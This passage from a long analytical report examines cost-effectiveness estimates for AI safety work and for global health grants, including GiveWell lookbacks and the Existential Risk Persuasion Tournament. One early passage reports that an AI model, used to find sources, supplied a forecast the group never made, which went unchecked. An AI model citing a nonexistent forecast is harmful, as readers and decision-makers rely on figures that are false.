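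Multiplying the inputs in the table gives about 1,700 lives, or $6.8 million. This is half of Hazem's $13.6 million, so the spreadsheet must contain another factor of about two. A reader then found a much larger discrepancy.

### A forecast that nobody made

Forty days after publication, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had never put the chance of catastrophe at 0.75%. Its 2022 estimate was 25%, and even its most optimistic member had given a figure above 0.75%. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, but no such forecast exists. The group's forecast dates from January 2023, and the member called it outdated. Hazem had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find sources and had probably not checked the number. Hazem warned that other numbers in the post were likely wrong too.

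The corrected probability is 33 times the original. With the other inputs fixed, this raises the career's estimated value from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. The higher risk also changes the model's discount on GiveWell donations, but only by about 1%.

This error made safety work look less valuable, so correcting it strengthened Hazem's conclusion. The Samotsvety member thought the post still worked as a conservative estimate, and had separately made an estimate close to the corrected result. But several readers had already praised the analysis without noticing that its main forecast was 33 times too low. They couldn't have spotted the error from the output, because nobody has an intuition for whether a career should be worth $5 million a year or $170 million.

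Estimates can be far off even about a project's cost, which somebody usually knows. The discussion that Trazzi started included a rough estimate for AnimalHarmBench, a test of whether AI models' answers risk harm to animals. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost about a tenth of what the estimate assumed.

Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration that sceptical assumptions imply a very high floor. However, an estimate is a floor only if every input is low. A 0.75% chance of catastrophe is low by most forecasters' standards, but a 5% fall in risk per doubling is not a lower limit, because safety research might achieve nothing.

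### Changing the other inputs

The table shows what happens to the $5.1 million when the inputs change and everything else in the model stays the same.

| Change | Equivalent GiveWell donations per year |
|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million |
| Chance of catastrophe 0.38% | $2.6 million |
| Chance of catastrophe 25% | $170 million |
| Risk falls 3% per doubling | $3.1 million |
| Risk falls 10% per doubling | $10 million |
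| 10% chance that nobody equally good would take the job | $1.7 million |
| Only people now alive count | $450,000 |
| 0.38%, 3%, 10% and only people now alive | $46,000 |
| 25% chance of catastrophe, and risk falls 10% per doubling | $340 million |

The 0.38% comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and Hazem reports about the same result for it, $2.5 million. But Hazem also reports $1 million for a 3% fall in risk per doubling, which doesn't follow from the model. The model multiplies its inputs, so cutting this one from 5% to 3% lowers the result by 40%, to $3.1 million. Using the 0.38% as well still gives about $1.6 million. With the other inputs at their defaults, the fall per doubling would have to be about 1% to give $1 million. In a reply to a commenter, Hazem gives this parameter as 7%.

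Hazem argues that rejecting AI safety work requires several sceptical beliefs at once, and that holding them all is overconfident. This is partly right, since the four cautious choices together reduce the estimate about 110-fold and none alone reduces it more than 11-fold. But the largest reduction comes from counting only people now alive, which is a moral view, and people can't be overconfident about it in the way they can about a forecast. The factual beliefs also tend to go together. For example, someone who thinks AI is already nearly safe may well think that more research would change little.

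The choice of comparison matters more than most of the inputs. Hazem assumed that the profits from founding a company would go to GiveWell's charities. As one commenter noted, a founder who takes the model seriously should fund AI safety instead. Paying for another researcher costs perhaps $70,000 to $150,000 a year, by NunoSempere's figures, so the founder would need to give away no more than 1/34 of $5.1 million to do as much good. Hazem chose GiveWell to persuade people who care about global poverty but doubt that AI is dangerous. The comparison makes sense in an argument with those sceptics, but $5.1 million is the wrong threshold for someone who already accepts the model.

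### The price of the whole field

NunoSempere avoids guessing what one researcher achieves by starting from the field as a whole. The model, which is several years old, divides what the AI safety community has cost by the risk it has removed. It has four inputs:

- The community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked on AI safety for three to seven years on average.

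The result ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, a factor of about 700, but the inputs allow a much wider range. If 300 people at $70,000 a year removed two percentage points of risk in three years, each basis point cost about $0.3 million. If 10,000 people at $150,000 a year removed a single basis point in seven years, it cost $10.5 billion, about 33,000 times as much.

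The published range is about what independent errors would produce. If the four ranges are treated as independent lognormal 90% intervals, the combined range spans a factor of about 640. But the errors may be correlated, since someone who counts only a small core of researchers as the safety community might also credit that group with removing less risk. The cost and the benefit would then be low together, which would narrow the range for the price.

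About two-thirds of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the assumed reduction in risk, and most of the rest from the size of the community. Knowing the exact reduction in risk would narrow the 640-fold range to about 40-fold, while knowing the exact cost per person would narrow it only to about 610-fold. But the reduction is the input with the least support. NunoSempere based the lower end on the judgment that the effect was not completely insignificant, and chose 2% as a reasonable upper end after judging that the effect was definitely below 5%. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the reduction could be larger, the community smaller, the careers much shorter and the people more expensive. All but the last of these changes would lower the cost per basis point of risk reduction.

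No one could have found the error in Hazem's forecast by using the model. If a researcher of average productivity costs $100,000 a year, Hazem's inputs imply a cost of about $280 million per basis point when the chance of catastrophe is 0.75%, and about $8 million when it is 25%. Both costs are within NunoSempere's range.

### Counting research instead of risk

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that measure programmes in *quality-adjusted research years* and do not estimate risk. One such unit is a year of work on adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) by an average research scientist at peak productivity. The models give more or less weight to work by other people or on other topics. A professor's time, for example, counts ten times as much as a research scientist's.

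*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies this measure to three events at machine-learning conferences: a social gathering, a workshop and a prize competition for detecting *trojans*, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The report builds its cost-effectiveness model in stages, which shows how far each set of assumptions moves the result. The figures are quality-adjusted research years per $1 million.

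| Assumptions included so far | Social | Workshop | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Weights for different kinds of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Relevance of their research | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, people leaving the field and a discount for later work | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

The last stage reduces every figure about 14-fold, mostly because the model discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. The order of the three events never changes. The discount affects all three about equally because they all influence research that starts immediately.

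The discount does affect comparisons with programmes for students, which the Center models separately in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Under the 20% annual discount, research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might have finished a doctorate, is worth 17% as much as research today. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful when AI is more advanced might instead increase its value by 20% a year, making the later work worth 4.3 times as much as today's. The student's research is worth 26 times as much under the second assumption as under the first.

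Relevance is the most influential input. Plausible views about which topics matter, and how many people an event persuades to switch topics, can change the result more than a thousandfold. The social cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 quality-adjusted research years. At about $15 per participant, that is roughly 0.4 years, or five months of a scientist's work, for each person who stayed more than five minutes. A small shift in each person's research over a long career could produce that much, but no one compared the attendees' later work with that of similar researchers who did not attend. The report recommends such comparisons for future programmes and says that most of its assumptions followed "a short moment of thought".

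By the same model, paying a talented scientist for a year to study trojans yields 170 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million, about 1/170 of the social's figure. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* points out that socials are hard to scale up, and doesn't conclude that funders should stop paying scientists. The social's result is also fragile, because higher labour costs could use up its small budget before it could support any participants.

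### Averages that depend on rare futures

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model compares the value of work on different causes. When users extend it far into the future, its results depend mostly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The value of each life hardly matters by comparison. If people settle space in every direction at a constant speed, going ten times as fast means they fill 1,000 times the volume by any given date. Any real chance of fast expansion therefore makes preventing extinction look extremely valuable. By default, the model avoids this by ignoring everything after the next thousand years.

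When the model includes a long future, 150,000 simulated runs are too few to show whether the average effect of a small AI risk project is positive or negative. The default is a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect, so it changes the risk in only about 5,400 runs, and it prevents or causes an extinction in very few of those. The average depends on whether the handful with the largest futures are successes or failures, so it swings between positive and negative from one batch of runs to the next and stabilizes only after billions of runs.

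More runs remove that noise but don't correct for correlations the model leaves out. Suppose a future on Earth is worth 1, a future in space is worth 1,000, and the two are equally likely. A project raises the chance of survival by 0.8 units if humanity would stay on Earth and lowers it by 0.2 units if humanity would spread into space. Its average effect on survival is 0.3 units. Multiplying that by the average value of the future gives a benefit of about 150, but multiplying each effect by the value of its own future and then averaging gives a loss of about 100. Rethink Priorities warn that a correlation of this kind, between backfiring and fast expansion, could make the expected value of such work massively negative.

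Converting the model's results into other units has also led to error. NunoSempere quotes the model's defaults for a large project as a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be about $130 million to $330 million per basis point, some 83 times higher. The project would meet NunoSempere's threshold for enthusiastic funding at the lower price, but would be far too expensive at the correct one.

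### The input that nobody has measured

More recent estimates also vary widely with their inputs. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the benefit of one researcher's work at about 40 years of life saved per year of work in a cautious case and about one million in a central case. Donating £3,000 a year to effective charities does slightly more good than working full-time on AI safety in the cautious case, but matching the researcher in the central case would take £62.5 million a year.

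A factor of 250 in that 24,000-fold gap comes from what the field is assumed to achieve. It is assumed to have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in the cautious case, and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% in the central one. The rest comes from the number of life-years at stake, the number of researchers and the time they have. The calculation never multiplies by the chance of extinction, so it is correct only if the cuts are in percentage points. If they are relative cuts to a 10% risk, both results are ten times too high.

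The economist Charles Jones asks more broadly how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; "OOMs" are orders of magnitude) gives his answer as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. These ranges don't match, because if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. Jones varies both the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it, and he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

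The table sets out what the main estimates assume about tractability.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of safety work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazem | Removes 5% of the risk per doubling | A forum comment |
| NunoSempere | The field has removed 1 to 200 basis points | Judgment |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | The field will remove 1 to 250 basis points | Judgment |
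| Rethink Priorities, small AI project | 96.4% chance of no effect; 70% chance that any effect is good | Defaults that users can change |
| *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* | None; counts research weighted by relevance | Views of staff and practitioners |

Two of the ranges nearly coincide, at 1 to 200 and 1 to 250 basis points. This agreement is weak confirmation, because people who choose round numbers for the least and the most that a small field could plausibly achieve are likely to choose similar ones, whatever the true values are.

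Hazem's 5% is the bottom of a 5% to 10% range that a commenter offered as a supposition in 2022. Even if the figure were right, an evaluator would still have to decide what is doubling. NunoSempere's ranges for the size of the community and the length of careers imply between 900 and 70,000 researcher-years so far. If each doubling removes the same share of the risk, one more year of research is worth about 17 times as much with a total of 900 as with Hazem's 15,000, and about a fifth as much with 70,000. Hazem cites a count in which the technical side of the field grows by about 21% a year, so it doubles in under four years. Researchers can observe the doubling but not the level of risk before and after it, so further growth won't show how much of the risk each doubling removes.

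### When the work might do harm

Dickens told Hazem that the model's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. He thought work on current systems might crowd out research that matters more for later ones, as well as making AI easier to sell. Hazem hadn't considered this, and suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The expected fall is then 8% per doubling, more than the original 5%, so allowing for harm in this way would raise the estimate from $5.1 million to about $8.2 million a year.

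Keeping the benefit at 5% per doubling isolates the effect of possible harm.

| Chance that the work raises the risk | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 10% | $4.1 million | $3.1 million |
| 25% | $2.6 million | 0 |
| 40% | $1.0 million | −$3.1 million |
| 60% | −$1.0 million | −$7.1 million |

Rethink Priorities' defaults are milder. They assume that if a small AI project has any effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is bad, but that the harm is only 30% as large as the benefit would have been. The expected value is then 61% of what it would be if every effect were good. With the same 30% chance, the project would be bad in expectation only if the harm were more than 2.3 times the size of the benefit.

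The field as a whole could conceivably do harm on that scale. NunoSempere notes that people close to the AI safety community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may have attracted investors interested only in its power. The model counts only benefits, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless. If the community has either removed 50 basis points of risk or added 200 by speeding up AI development, its expected effect is negative when the chance that it added risk is above 20%.

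Even if past AI safety work did net harm, that wouldn't prove that the next grant will. NunoSempere suggests that AI may already have so much attention that safety work can't draw much more. That would address the worry about publicity, but not Dickens's worry about research that helps companies sell their products, which could apply to a grant made today. Whether a grant does harm probably depends on the project. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* predicts that some people's work will do net harm, but notes that everyone disagrees about whose.

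Dickens thought understanding how harm arises was more important than adding a parameter for it. In his view, people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Yudkowsky expected the effect of anyone's work on AI to outweigh everything else they do in life, but warned that researchers who exaggerate their progress do harm by encouraging false hope. Higher stakes make this problem worse. If work has a 60% chance of doing as much harm as it could do good, correcting the chance of catastrophe from 0.75% to 25% raises the expected loss from $1 million to $34 million a year.

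## How cost-effectiveness estimates have held up where they could be checked

Health charities and government departments get much more feedback on their estimates than AI safety funders do. They can find out what a programme cost, how many people it reached, and occasionally whether fewer of them died. Their record gives some idea of how far off careful estimates are, in which direction, and why.

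### A hundredfold error in a reference work

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies, estimated that treating common intestinal worms cost $3.41 per *disability-adjusted life-year* (DALY) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The report ranked only hygiene promotion as more cost-effective. The chapter with the estimate had 18 authors, and an article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited its figures.

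GiveWell's 2011 *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet behind the estimate. GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet after spending months asking six scholars how the calculation worked. Correcting the errors raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, 96 times the published figure. The people who produced the estimate confirmed the major errors.

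Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only 5% of those at risk develop it, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold. A mistake about the size of the population inflated that number about fivefold more. An earlier publication had also swapped two severity weights, so the impairment counted as nearly as bad as blindness instead of about as bad as anaemia, a further factor of 19. Together, these three errors inflated the benefit attributed to preventing this symptom about 1,850-fold. Correcting them changed the total benefit by a much smaller factor, so other symptoms must account for most of the corrected benefit.

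A comparison with official statistics exposed the problem. The inputs implied that this one symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America, while the official figure for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000.

GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too high. The spreadsheet left out most long-term effects, and including them lowered the cost to about $138. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, separately estimated about $83, mainly because he assumed a lower cost per child treated. For schistosomiasis, another worm disease, he estimated $28 to $70 per DALY, about a tenth of the report's $336 to $692, because newer research rated the disease as more severe. (The report had misprinted its figure elsewhere as $3.36 to $6.92.) GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80. By that estimate, the published figure was too low by a factor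 of 9 to 23, and the corrected one was too high by a factor of 4 to 11.

The checkers also made mistakes. GiveWell at first missed one of the five errors and mishandled the long-term effects. An outside reader later worked through the spreadsheets and reported a couple more errors, none nearly as dramatic, in a post that GiveWell (2013) published.

### An income effect from one experiment

The strongest case for deworming now is that treated children may earn more as adults. SoGive explains that this case relies on follow-ups 10, 15 and 20 years after an experiment in Busia, Kenya. Some critics consider the gains implausibly large, so GiveWell multiplies the income effect by 0.13, according to titotal.

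This *replicability adjustment* is GiveWell's judgment about what would happen if researchers repeated the experiment many times under ideal conditions. GiveWell gives little weight, 0.13, to a randomised experiment with 20 years of follow-up. In the shrinkage formula, with a prior centred on no effect, that weight means that the standard deviation of the errors is 2.6 times that of the true effects.

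GiveWell's model assumed that the gains from deworming continue for 40 years without declining. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* found that this assumption conflicts with the data from the main study, and that letting the gains decline would cut the total benefit by 60%. GiveWell replied that it had strong prior beliefs about how the effect develops, and that it already discounted deworming heavily. The second reply holds only if the 0.13 adjustment accounts for decay as well as for the chance that the study's result was luck.

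Estimates based on more trials seem to change less under outside scrutiny. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* applied most of its proposed changes to the model for malaria nets at once, and the estimated effect fell by 29%.

### Grants that GiveWell assessed again

In 2025, GiveWell began publishing *lookbacks*, in which staff revisit a grant, usually two or three years later, and compare the original estimate with a new one. The table shows five results.

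| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it later concluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | Cost per child halved |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Deficiency was rarer, and more children would have had supplements anyway |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About 5 million users | About 2 million | Few households used them, and monitoring missed this |
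| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Original cost-effectiveness estimate | About the same | Child deaths fell roughly as expected |
| Fortify Health, fortified flour | Original cost-effectiveness estimate | About twice as good | More people reached, for less money |

The first two rows come from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025). When GiveWell made the grants, it thought vitamin A was about 24 times as cost-effective as its benchmark of giving cash to poor households, and vaccination about 11 times. The lookbacks reversed the ranking, putting vitamin A at 2 to 11 times, depending on the state, and vaccination at about 25. The ranking by cost per death averted also reversed, with the cost falling from about $4,000 to $2,200 for vaccination and rising from $2,500 to $12,200 for vitamin A. A donor who could afford only one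 grant would have chosen the less cost-effective one, but funding both would have averted about 8,350 deaths instead of the expected 6,500.

New Incentives' cost per child fell as the program grew and its staff found savings. The Nigerian currency also lost value, so each donated dollar bought more. GiveWell has not established how much each factor contributed. No one should expect a model to predict a devaluation, so the estimate could have been far off even with a perfect analysis of the evidence available at the time.

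Most lookbacks don't observe the final outcome either. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, programme director Alex Cohen said his team had no new trial of New Incentives and was still extrapolating from an older one. The figure of 7,900 deaths therefore also comes from a model, though one with better data on costs and enrolment. Twelve days after publishing the first lookbacks, GiveWell found a mistake in the one for New Incentives. Correcting it raised the estimate of deaths averted by all its funding for the programme from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

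Researchers came closer to a real test of the malaria net grant by comparing children born at different times relative to local net campaigns. According to GiveWell's recap of a webinar, the campaigns cut the risk of child death by about 25%. GiveWell concluded that the grant had been about as cost-effective as it first estimated.

For Fortify Health, GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) credit a 30-fold increase in flour production and spending well below budget.

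### When a programme meets its targets and few people use it

GiveWell's estimate of how much chlorinating water reduces child deaths rose sharply before it fell. Until 2020, GiveWell inferred a reduction of roughly 3% from chlorination's effect on diarrhoea. Then a team led by the economist Michael Kremer pooled the deaths recorded in randomised trials, and by 2022 GiveWell's estimate was 14%, according to *Dispensers for Safe Water*. That year, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million, which it estimated to be seven times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

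GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, found that Evidence Action had installed the expected 24,000 new water-treatment dispensers and spent 8% less than planned over two years. Evidence Action's own monitoring showed 56% of households treating their water, against a forecast of 55%. But a survey in Kenya suggested about 40% fewer users than the charity had believed. GiveWell provisionally assumed a 25% shortfall in Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence yet, and lowered its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness from seven times that of cash transfers to five times.

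That correction was in the right direction but far too small. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reported that independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi found about a third as many users as expected. If the rest of the original model were right, that would lower the estimate from seven times cash to between two and three times.

Some of the shortfall came from weak delivery. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* estimates that about 30% of the sampled dispensers had no chlorine, and adds that some families ignored full ones. Biased measurement hid the problem. The volunteers who promoted the dispensers also helped list the households to survey, and people who had never used a dispenser tended to drop out of the sample. Evidence Action's own staff then judged chlorine levels by matching colours on a wheel. GiveWell thinks five or six such problems combined to cause the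 discrepancy. Each could have been small, since six errors that each inflate a figure by 20% multiply to a factor of about three. Supervisors phoned some of the households again, but this checked only whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the procedure was biased.

GiveWell's decision also depended on how much money it had. In 2022, it considered grants that were five to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By September 2025, it had less money relative to the grants it could make, and was looking for about ten times. The grant would no longer have qualified even if the original estimate had been exactly right.

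### Published trials and complete records

Published trials can mislead even when each one is sound, because researchers and journals favour striking results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured this for nudges, which are small changes, such as a reworded letter, that encourage people to take up a service or comply with a rule. The paper compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States.

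Nudges in the journal studies raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those tested by the government units. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the 7.3-point difference. Small trials produce noisy estimates, and if mainly the large estimates are published, their average is too high. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge each group tested.

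DellaVigna and Linos did not follow the same nudges from small trials to large ones, so their result does not show that interventions weaken when governments expand them, though people often cite it as evidence of this. Most of the gap would have existed even if nudges worked equally well at any scale. A funder who blames the gap on weak delivery will try to improve management, which won't address the missing trials.

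An earlier version of the study also asked people to predict the government results. DellaVigna and Linos report that most people overestimated them, but that those who worked on nudges professionally were almost perfectly calibrated. Perhaps they had seen more of the failures. AI safety funders could get some of the same benefit by recording the outcome of every project they fund, including projects that produce nothing worth publishing.

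### Do estimates usually fall?

The deworming error is a poor guide to how often estimates are badly wrong. GiveWell examined that figure because it ranked second on a long list and did not fit what GiveWell already knew about costs. The optimizer's curse implies that estimates at the top of a list are more likely to contain favourable errors. An error that made a treatment look 100 times worse than it is would put it near the bottom, where hardly anyone would check.

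GiveWell chose its first two lookbacks because the grants were large or important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform new decisions. That is a fairer sample, and it includes large increases in estimated cost-effectiveness. Outside the lookbacks, GiveWell concluded in 2024 that cash transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell rates other programmes as multiples of cash, so a programme rated at ten times its old estimate for cash is now only about three times as cost-effective as cash.

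If the dispensers are measured by number of users, the later figures in the table are about 1.8, 0.2, 0.33, 1 and 2 times the originals. Their geometric mean is about 0.75, so these estimates were somewhat too high on average, but five cases are too few to rule out chance. The spread of the errors is more informative, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The true errors are probably larger, because an original estimate and its lookback often share assumptions, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake that is in both.

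The sample also leaves out every grant GiveWell rejected. Lookbacks on funded grants can reveal overestimates that led to bad grants, but not underestimates that led funders to reject good ones. Cohen recalled that New Incentives was near the threshold when GiveWell first considered it. With a slightly lower estimate, GiveWell might have turned it down and never learned that the programme was twice as good as it looked.

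### Advising governments

GiveWell's grants to organisations that advise health ministries resemble AI policy work more closely than its grants for nets or vaccines do. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five such programmes, worth about $45 million, and found that far more people were getting the targeted treatments than before. In Liberia, for example, the share of women tested for syphilis at antenatal clinics rose from 11% to 88%. GiveWell would probably make the grants again, but has little confidence in that judgment because it doesn't know what the governments would have done without the advice.

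Sources disagreed even about the observable results of an iron supplement programme in Indian schools. The charity's surveys showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17. GiveWell could not say whether either figure met expectations, because it had never written down a forecast of coverage. Its model had used only the increase caused by the grant, which nobody can observe. An AI safety funder who estimates basis points of risk will have the same problem unless they also forecast something observable, such as two companies adopting a testing method by 2028.

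GiveWell decided to spend less time on detailed models of this kind of grant and more on each organisation's record and its relationships with officials. The programmes had developed in ways that none of the models had predicted. In Tanzania, help with forecasting demand for a pneumonia drug also improved the ministry's forecasts for other supplies. In Liberia, the World Food Programme took over the warehouses. GiveWell still builds models for such grants but now wants simpler ones whose inputs match the data it collects.

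### From health grants to AI safety

A sceptic can argue from this record that estimates based on less evidence need larger corrections. The estimate for malaria nets, which is based on many trials, held up well. GiveWell cuts the income effect of deworming, which is based on one main experiment, almost eightfold. Hazem's estimate of a safety researcher's value depends on a figure from a forum comment for how much risk falls per doubling, so by this reasoning it should be cut even more.

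The true values of AI safety projects may also vary more than those of health programmes, which would offset the larger errors in their estimates. Suppose the true values of health programmes have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and errors in their estimates have one of 0.45, as in the lookbacks. An estimate then gets a weight of 0.55. If the errors for AI safety projects have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and their true values vary no more than those of health programmes, the weight falls to 0.06. But if their true values have a standard deviation of 2.2 orders of magnitude, the weight is 0.55 again, and the AI estimate needs no larger correction than the health one.

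This reply assumes a spread so wide that about one project in six would be at least 160 times as good as the median, and another one in six would achieve less than a 160th of the median. That is not absurd for research, where most papers change little and a few matter a great deal. Past trials give at least a rough idea of the spread for health programmes, but for AI safety it is mostly a guess by people who have seen only estimates.

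Some causes of past revisions would be harder to detect in AI safety work than others. AI safety funders can check costs as easily as GiveWell can. They can also ask whether another funder would have paid for the work, the kind of question GiveWell got partly wrong for vitamin A. The dispenser case is more worrying, because a fellowship can fill every place on budget, just as Evidence Action installed every dispenser, and still have little effect on risk. GiveWell found the shortfall by testing people's water, but funders have no comparable test for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

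The record of health estimates can still suggest a minimum error. Suppose each of the four uncertain factors in the invented $1 million grant is as reliable as a whole GiveWell estimate, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the product is then 0.9 orders of magnitude, and its 90% interval spans a factor of about 900, not the 100 the evaluator assumed. The reliability assumption is generous to the grant, since GiveWell had trials and field data to work from.

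With the prior standard deviation still at 0.5 orders of magnitude, the wider error raises the grant's corrected median cost from about $1,300 to about $2,100 per expected life saved if a typical AI safety grant is as good as bed nets. If a typical grant is a hundred times worse, the cost rises from about $20,000 to about $70,000. The first cost stays below the $4,000 for bed nets and the second stays above it, so the donor's choice doesn't change.

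## How accurate the forecasts and expert judgments behind the estimates are

AI safety evaluators mostly rely on people's judgments of how likely a catastrophe is, when advanced AI will arrive and what a project will achieve, whereas health evaluators can measure many of their inputs. Researchers can test such judgments if people state a probability and the question has a deadline. They have tested hundreds of thousands of forecasts of world events a few months away, and forecasts of a handful of measures of AI progress over a few years, but nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction.

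### A tournament about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range forecasts. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or existential risk in general.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of specialists for a second discussion, and everyone forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and treats the results as its gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, though it accepts that they may be wrong. According to *Results from the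 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers encouraged both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But a reward for accuracy is a weak incentive on a question about 2100, and anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, with a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median. Hazem used the superforecasters' figure in a more sceptical version of the career estimate.

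The invented grant costs $250 per expected life saved if the risk is 10%. The cost rises to about $830 with the experts' figure of 3%, and to about $6,600 with the superforecasters' 0.38%. A donor comparing the grant with bed nets, at $4,000 per life saved, would therefore fund it using the experts' figure but not the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for support for their existing views and had little fear of being embarrassed by events soon. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which Karger and colleagues think fits the second explanation.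 This pattern would also fit if the danger lies mostly in later decades.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

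### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

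| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by only about three to one. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to one. Being right about how fast AI improves also doesn't guarantee being right about whether it will cause human extinction.

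Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters were closer because they expected less change, which had made their AI forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

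Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the mechanical rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. A funder can use both methods when forecasting something like the number of people a programme will train. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction, because assuming no change gives it a probability of zero and there is no trend to extend.

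The organisers wanted to know whether short-run accuracy would show whose long-run judgments to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were close to zero. This is a weak test, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and many of them had nothing to do with AI. Still, a donor can't defend the 0.38% estimate by saying that it comes from the better forecasters. The experts' better record on AI progress is a modest reason to lean towards their 3% estimate.

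More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Which way forecasts of AI progress have erred

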